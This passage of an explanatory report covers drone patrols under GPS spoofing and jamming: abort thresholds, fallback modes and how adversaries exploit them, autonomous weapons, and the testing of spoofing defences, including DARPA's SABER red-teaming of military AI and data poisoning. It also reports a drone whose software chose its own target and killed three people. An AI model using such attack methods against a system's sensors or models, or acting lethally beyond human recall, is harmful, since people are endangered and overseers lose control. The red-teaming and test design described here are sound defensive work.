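The expected losses of the two choices are equal when 20p = 1 − p, so p = 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Above that, aborting has the lower expected loss. The detector in the earlier example was right in 4.7 per cent of its alarms, so an operator who knew nothing else would have almost no reason to prefer either choice.

A cheap check changes this. Suppose it costs 0.1 and is as reliable as the volunteers who compared camera views with a map, catching 78 per cent of false positions and wrongly rejecting 16 per cent of true ones. If the operator always acts on the result, the expected cost is

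check: 0.1 + (0.22 × 20 × p) + (0.16 × (1 − p))

| Probability that the message is false | Continue | Abort | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Continue |
| 4.7% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.46 | Check |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.68 | Check |
| 20% | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.11 | Abort |

With these numbers, checking is best when the chance that the message is false is between about 1.6 and 14 per cent. At 20 per cent, the operator should abort without checking, because even a reassuring result would leave a 6 per cent chance that the message is false, which is still high enough to justify aborting.

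If the check cannot finish before the deadline, the operator has to go back to the 4.8 per cent threshold. At a probability of 10 per cent, this means aborting, with an expected loss of 0.90 instead of 0.68. The operator can often gain time, though. Turning drone 2 away from the border does little harm and gives the operator two minutes for a check that would not have fitted into 30 seconds. This is why, under the procedure, the operator makes the vehicle safe before investigating.

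The unit should decide in advance what happens when time runs out. Without a default, the action tends to go ahead because nobody has stopped it. For the convoy, the default could be to wait.

The threshold depends heavily on how much worse one error is than the other. If losing the convoy is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. The calculation also treats each decision separately, but an adversary who can trigger a convincing alarm every day can make the unit abort every day. If acting on a false message is 20 times as bad as a needless abort, 20 such days do as much harm as one false message. A faster or more reliable check is a better response than routinely ignoring alarms.

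Aborting can also be dangerous. EASA reports that false "pull up" warnings have led to steep climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers, and that these warnings take priority over alerts about nearby traffic. FAA slides from 2024 describe the pilot's dilemma as whether to ignore the warning or carry out a mandatory evasive manoeuvre. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup offers a partial solution, which depends on the source of the warning. Some terrain warnings come from a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly. Satellite spoofing does not affect these, and crews should obey them without delay. Other warnings rely on satellite positioning, and crews may switch them off at cruising height if their company allows it.

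### Hold, return, land or carry on

The right fallback mode depends on what the drone has lost. If it has lost only its link, it can fly home by itself. If it has lost only its position, the operator can steer it using its camera. If it has lost both, it can rely only on its own sensors.

| Fallback mode | What it needs | Main cost | How an adversary could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | A trusted position or a fixed view of the ground | The battery runs down | Keep jamming until the battery is low, or shoot at a drone that stays in one area |
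| Return | A trusted position or a route the camera can recognise | The road goes unwatched | Follow the drone to the ground station, or send it false positions on the way |
| Land | A reliable height and a clear place below | The unit may lose the drone | Trigger the landing where the enemy can collect the drone and its keys |
| Continue on its own sensors | A camera, inertial sensors and an onboard model | Nobody can correct a mistake | Place decoys that an operator might have recognised |

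Inertial navigation alone is not enough for most of these. If its error grew as in the earlier example, it would reach 1.2 km after ten minutes. The drone could land close to the intended place if it landed within a minute, but it would need landmarks to find its way home from ten minutes away.

Steering a drone by camera shifts the work to a person. In one region, the GPS Spoofing Workgroup counted 382 cases in six months in which spoofing forced air traffic controllers to direct aircraft by radar. The patrol has one operator, who can pay less attention to the other three drones while steering drone 2.

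According to the workgroup, a typical spoofing encounter now begins with jamming, which makes the receiver more vulnerable to the false signal that follows. If a drone heads for home when it is jammed and then accepts the first signal it receives, the adversary could guide it. After any interruption, the drone should treat satellite positions as suspect until they pass the test for restoring trust.

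A useful rule from Hayden and colleagues is that an automatic response should not be able to cause more harm than the attack alone would have caused. An automatic landing over enemy territory breaks this rule, because a few seconds of jamming would make the patrol lose a drone and a key, when it might otherwise have lost only some pictures.

For the patrol, a drone that has lost only its link could hold for one minute, then return to a point some distance from the ground station. If it has also lost its position, it could follow the road by camera towards friendly territory and land there. Varying the route would make an ambush harder, but friendly air defences need to know where a silent drone may appear. Choosing at random from a few agreed routes is a reasonable compromise.

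An adversary can predict the other steps too. If every alarm stops the convoy, an adversary can trigger one beside an ambush, so planners should choose safe waiting places in advance. Sending drone 3 to check on drone 2 may take it away from the stretch of road the adversary wants to use. An adversary could also make a drone's accurate reports look false so that the patrol isolates it. The patrol can limit the damage by isolating one source at a time and restoring it if an independent check clears it.

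### Pressure towards weapons that need no link

An unarmed drone that carries on without a link risks taking bad pictures or being lost, but on an armed drone, software can end up choosing whom or what to attack. UNIDIR's *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as one response to interference and vulnerable communications, because they can select and engage targets without a person being involved at the time.

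In dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, warned in October 2026 that AI was on track to crowd out human decisions in war. He says that AI shortens the time between finding a target and striking it, and that opaque systems increase the risk of error and unintended escalation. Few rules address the interference behind this trend. The International Telecommunication Union regulates radio frequencies between countries, but Gaur reports that its rules exclude military uses. International humanitarian law still applies.

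The military case is clearest in the last seconds of an attack. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia and Ukraine routinely use software that keeps a drone locked on to a target an operator has already chosen, even after jamming has cut the link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The figure is the ministry's own and may partly reflect more attempts.

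Jamming is also a broader argument for autonomy, because if every weapon aborts when it loses its link, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer. This is a good reason to let a drone navigate by itself, and perhaps to let it finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen. It is a weaker reason to let software choose the target, because there are other ways to resist jamming. UNIDIR mentions fibre-optic cables, which carry commands without radio, although the drone has to trail the cable.

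An attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows the danger of launching a weapon that cannot be recalled. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Hindustan Times, Russian operators launched drones towards a petrol station. The drones had no antennas for receiving further orders. One drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Because it had no command link, neither jamming nor an order from its own operators could have stopped it.

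The spoofing defences in the patrol's procedure also depend on someone being able to intervene. If a decoy or false position misleads a weapon that has no link to an operator, nobody can compare its camera view with a map. The weapon could run its own checks and abort when they disagree, but an adversary could then cause a disagreement to stop the attack. Its designers would have to accept some failed attacks to avoid striking the wrong people.

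Governments agreed in early September 2026 on a text about what autonomous weapons are and what limits should apply to them. The 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were due to discuss in November whether to begin negotiating binding rules.

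## Testing whether the defence works

A unit can test its spoofing detector on recorded flights, its operators in a simulator and its written procedure in a tabletop exercise, but a patrol can still lose a drone to spoofing even if all three pass.

The false position could carry drone 2 over the border in 90 seconds. Engineers might accept a detector that raises the alarm within 70 seconds, trainers might accept operators who choose the right response within 15, and the procedure might allow 10 seconds to send the order and start the turn. Each part would meet its limit, but the full response could take 95 seconds. These times are illustrative.

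Other failures appear only when the parts interact. The alarm may arrive while the operator is steering drone 4 by hand. A detector trained on motion data may classify the turn that makes drone 2 safe as abnormal and set off a second alarm. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, warns that technical metrics may not reflect how well a module or system performs in operations. Similarly, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and surroundings affect each other.

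### A test plan for the patrol

The test director takes the alterations from the top of the table of trusted messages: a poisoned search plan, a false position, a false flood report and a false "bridge clear". Each needs a crude version and a subtle one. The director adds clean runs and ordinary faults, and randomises the order and timing. Some shifts should contain no attack. Only the director and a safety officer know the schedule.

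The team also writes down what counts as success before the first run. The pass marks below are illustrative.

| Measure | What the team records | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Attack runs in which the detector or operator flags the altered message in time | 95% |
| Correct diagnosis | Flagged attacks in which the operator names the source that is wrong | 80% |
| Time to a safe state | Seconds from the first false message until it can no longer cause the harm | Within the deadline in 95% of attack runs |
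| Needless aborts | Runs the crew abandons although it was safe to continue | At most 5% |
| Mission result | Convoys that leave on time, on a road a camera has recently viewed | At least 80% of the rate in clean runs |

An average can hide a failure to reach a safe state in time. If nine runs take 40 seconds and the tenth takes 200, the average is 56 seconds, well inside the 90-second deadline, even though one drone has crossed the border. The last two rows show whether a crew stays safe only by recalling every drone at the first sign of anything unusual.

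Testing every combination of conditions is usually impossible. Six conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and a good or poor radio link, give 64 combinations. Six well-chosen runs can cover every pair of settings at least once. These runs can reveal failures that occur only when two particular settings are combined, but they are far too few to estimate how often those failures happen.

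### Attackers who can adapt

If the attacks come from a fixed list, the test soon measures how well the defenders have learned the list. The attacking team should therefore see what failed, change its approach and try again. It can start with only what an enemy could observe from outside, and later receive the detector's thresholds and the crew's procedure. If the attacks succeed only with those details, the defence depends on keeping them secret.

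Adaptation makes the results hard to count because the tenth attempt is not the same test as the first. Separating the search for weaknesses from the measurement helps. During the search, the attackers adapt freely, and the team records what they find and how many hours it takes. Both sides then stop making changes, and the team runs the strongest attacks repeatedly with crews who have not seen them.

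### How many runs are enough

Suppose the patrol handles every attack correctly in a series of runs. If its true success rate were p, the chance of n successes in a row would be pⁿ. For a rate of 95 per cent and 59 runs,

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

A patrol with a true success rate of 95 per cent or less has at most a 4.8 per cent chance of completing 59 independent runs without a failure. Completing all 59 without a failure therefore supports a success rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Fifty-eight runs are slightly too few, because the chance is then up to 5.1 per cent.

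The table gives the number of runs needed at the same level of confidence.

| Success rate to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The 59-run test is the shortest that can support a success rate of 95 per cent, but a good patrol will often fail it. A patrol with a true rate of 98 per cent has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. It has a 55 per cent chance of passing the longer test of 124 runs, which allows two failures.

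The team has to choose the number of runs and permitted failures before testing starts. If a patrol with a true rate of 95 per cent took the 59-run test five times, it would have a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once. Reporting only that pass would be misleading. If the team fixes a fault after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

The runs must also be independent. Ten runs by one crew are less informative than one run by each of ten crews, because a crew that misunderstands an alarm will probably do so every time. If the results of any two runs by the same crew have a correlation of 0.1, an illustrative figure, sixty runs by six crews provide about as much information as 32 independent runs. If none of the sixty fails, they support a rate of only about 91 per cent. Spreading the sixty runs over twenty crews raises this to about 94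 per cent.

Even a perfect result covers only the kinds of attack in the test. The patrol could stop 59 sudden jumps of 40 m and still miss every drift of 0.2 m per second, which the inertial check cannot detect. An adversary who discovered this would use only slow drifts, and the patrol's success rate would fall from 100 per cent to zero. Mixing the attacks does not solve this, because six kinds of attack in 59 runs would get about ten runs each, and ten runs without a failure support a success rate of only 74 per cent for that kind. A unit with limited time should test the one or two most harmful kinds of attack properly and describe the other results as a search for weaknesses.

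### Simulation, laboratory and field

| Setting | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Hundreds of runs with real operators, including attacks too dangerous to try outdoors | Anything the programmers did not model |
| Laboratory with real equipment | Whether the actual receiver, autopilot and radio accept a false message | Weather, terrain, distance and the strain of a real mission |
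| Live exercise | The whole patrol in real conditions | Rare events, secret techniques and signals that would endanger others |

In a laboratory, technicians can feed a false satellite signal into the drone's real receiver by cable, so that the signal doesn't leak out, while a computer simulates the flight. This tests the receiver, which a test run entirely in simulation would leave out.

Live exercises come closest to war, but the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible". The report says testers therefore need simulations and should compare the simulations' predictions with physical tests. In the chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as the constraints on live testing, and asks for more GPS and data-link jammers to recreate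 a modern threat. Simulations also have gaps. For example, recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated for operational tests.

Crowded spectrum and the need for secrecy have long made live electronic warfare training difficult. Shephard Media's *Crowded spectrum and operational security pose major challenges for US electronic warfare* reports that officials described both problems at a conference in late 2022. Frederick Moorfield of the Pentagon's information office said that testing and training faced increasing restrictions as more civilian and military users shared the same frequencies. Vice Admiral Jeffrey Trussler said the US Navy did not want its exercises to reveal how it used the spectrum, because it is hard to do anything unobserved. The Navy partly addressed these problems by mixing live and simulated forces,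 as it had done in eight large exercises over the previous year.

Secrecy can also make the attacks less realistic. If testers aren't allowed to use the best techniques they know the enemy has, the patrol passes a test against a weaker opponent than it will meet. Testers can't describe those techniques in a public report, but they can state whether they held any back.

### DARPA's SABER programme

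In March 2025 DARPA asked for proposals for SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month programme to build a model red team for military AI. The programme is needed, according to DARPA's *SABER* page, because researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI under conditions they controlled and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

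DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes two planned nine-month exercises. The red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a goal in the first, and to make rotary-wing drones fail their missions in the second. Each exercise has four week-long experiments, the first using existing techniques to provide a baseline and the other three using new ones. The red team begins without passwords, hidden access or a copy of the model. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work has focused too much on the model, and that an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

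DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are weights. DARPA wants the score to rise above the baseline by 10, 20 and then 40 per cent. These are targets for the attackers, not findings about how vulnerable the systems are. A higher score does not necessarily mean more damage. For example, with equal weights of one third and P, T and C all at 0.5, the score is 2. If the attackers cut T to 0.2, the score rises by 25 per cent, to 2.5, although the vehicle is no slower than before.

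The public record so far consists of plans and contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million award in May. Kitware's contract lasts two years, so final results may not come before 2028.

SABER will also leave parts of the patrol untested. It concentrates on models that interpret sensor data rather than generative ones, such as the planning assistant. Its rules exclude attacks that bypass the AI to take over the steering, so a forged flight order would not count.

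### What the rules require

The most relevant US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems that took effect that December. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its users, including whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Survivability tests must include data poisoning and evasion attacks such as adversarial patterns. Testers must also withhold a set of test data from the developers. Like SABER, the manual does not cover generative AI, so a unit would have to write its own test for the planning assistant.

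The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) has applied to all the department's systems since February 2026. It requires testers independent of the developers, a baseline of normal performance before the attack, and a check that the system recovers in the time the mission allows. Tests should use representative operators and defenders where practicable. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires representative users in operational cyber tests.

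The Department of Defense gave further advice on testing in two 2025 guidebooks. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* calls it critical to test how well people and machines work together, and whether users trust a system as much as it deserves. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* covers systems that need little or no human control.

These rules may change soon. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of the year. The Pentagon may also lack the people to carry out these policies. DOT&E says it needs more trained cyber red teams and plans to study the effects of recent cuts to the test workforce.

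Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 lists an alliance-wide capacity for testing AI among its aims. That aim does not specify which attacks a unit should test or how many runs it should complete.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version tested. The Department of War's list of changes to assess includes software releases, new components, newly found vulnerabilities, new attack techniques, a change of mission and changes to connected outside systems. A patrol's system could therefore need retesting because headquarters has changed its own software.

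Repeating the full test after every update would be too expensive. Instead, the patrol could save the recordings from its 20 most informative attacks and replay them automatically against each new version. Passing all 20 would support a success rate of only 86 per cent, but the replays would quickly reveal an update that had broken something.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Routine software update | The saved attacks and some clean recordings |
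| New image or language model | The search for weaknesses, then full runs with crews |
| New training data, or a move to different terrain | Clean runs first, to see whether false alarms have risen, then the saved attacks |
| New adversary technique | Runs with that technique, even if nothing in the patrol has changed |
| New display or procedure | Full runs with crews |

### Signs of a weak test report

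A reader who was not at the test can still look for these problems:

- The report gives a hit rate but no false alarms or needless aborts.
- It counts messages as if they were separate attacks. The ground robot's ten-minute recording contained about 6,000 samples but only one attack.
- The detector had already seen the same attacks in training.
- The operators knew when an attack would come, or every run contained one.
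- The attackers had one try and no chance to adapt.
- The report says that no attack succeeded but does not say how many the team tried, or of what kinds.
- The pass mark first appears next to the results.
- Nobody compared the simulation with real equipment.
- The report does not identify the versions of the model and software, so nobody can tell whether the result still applies.
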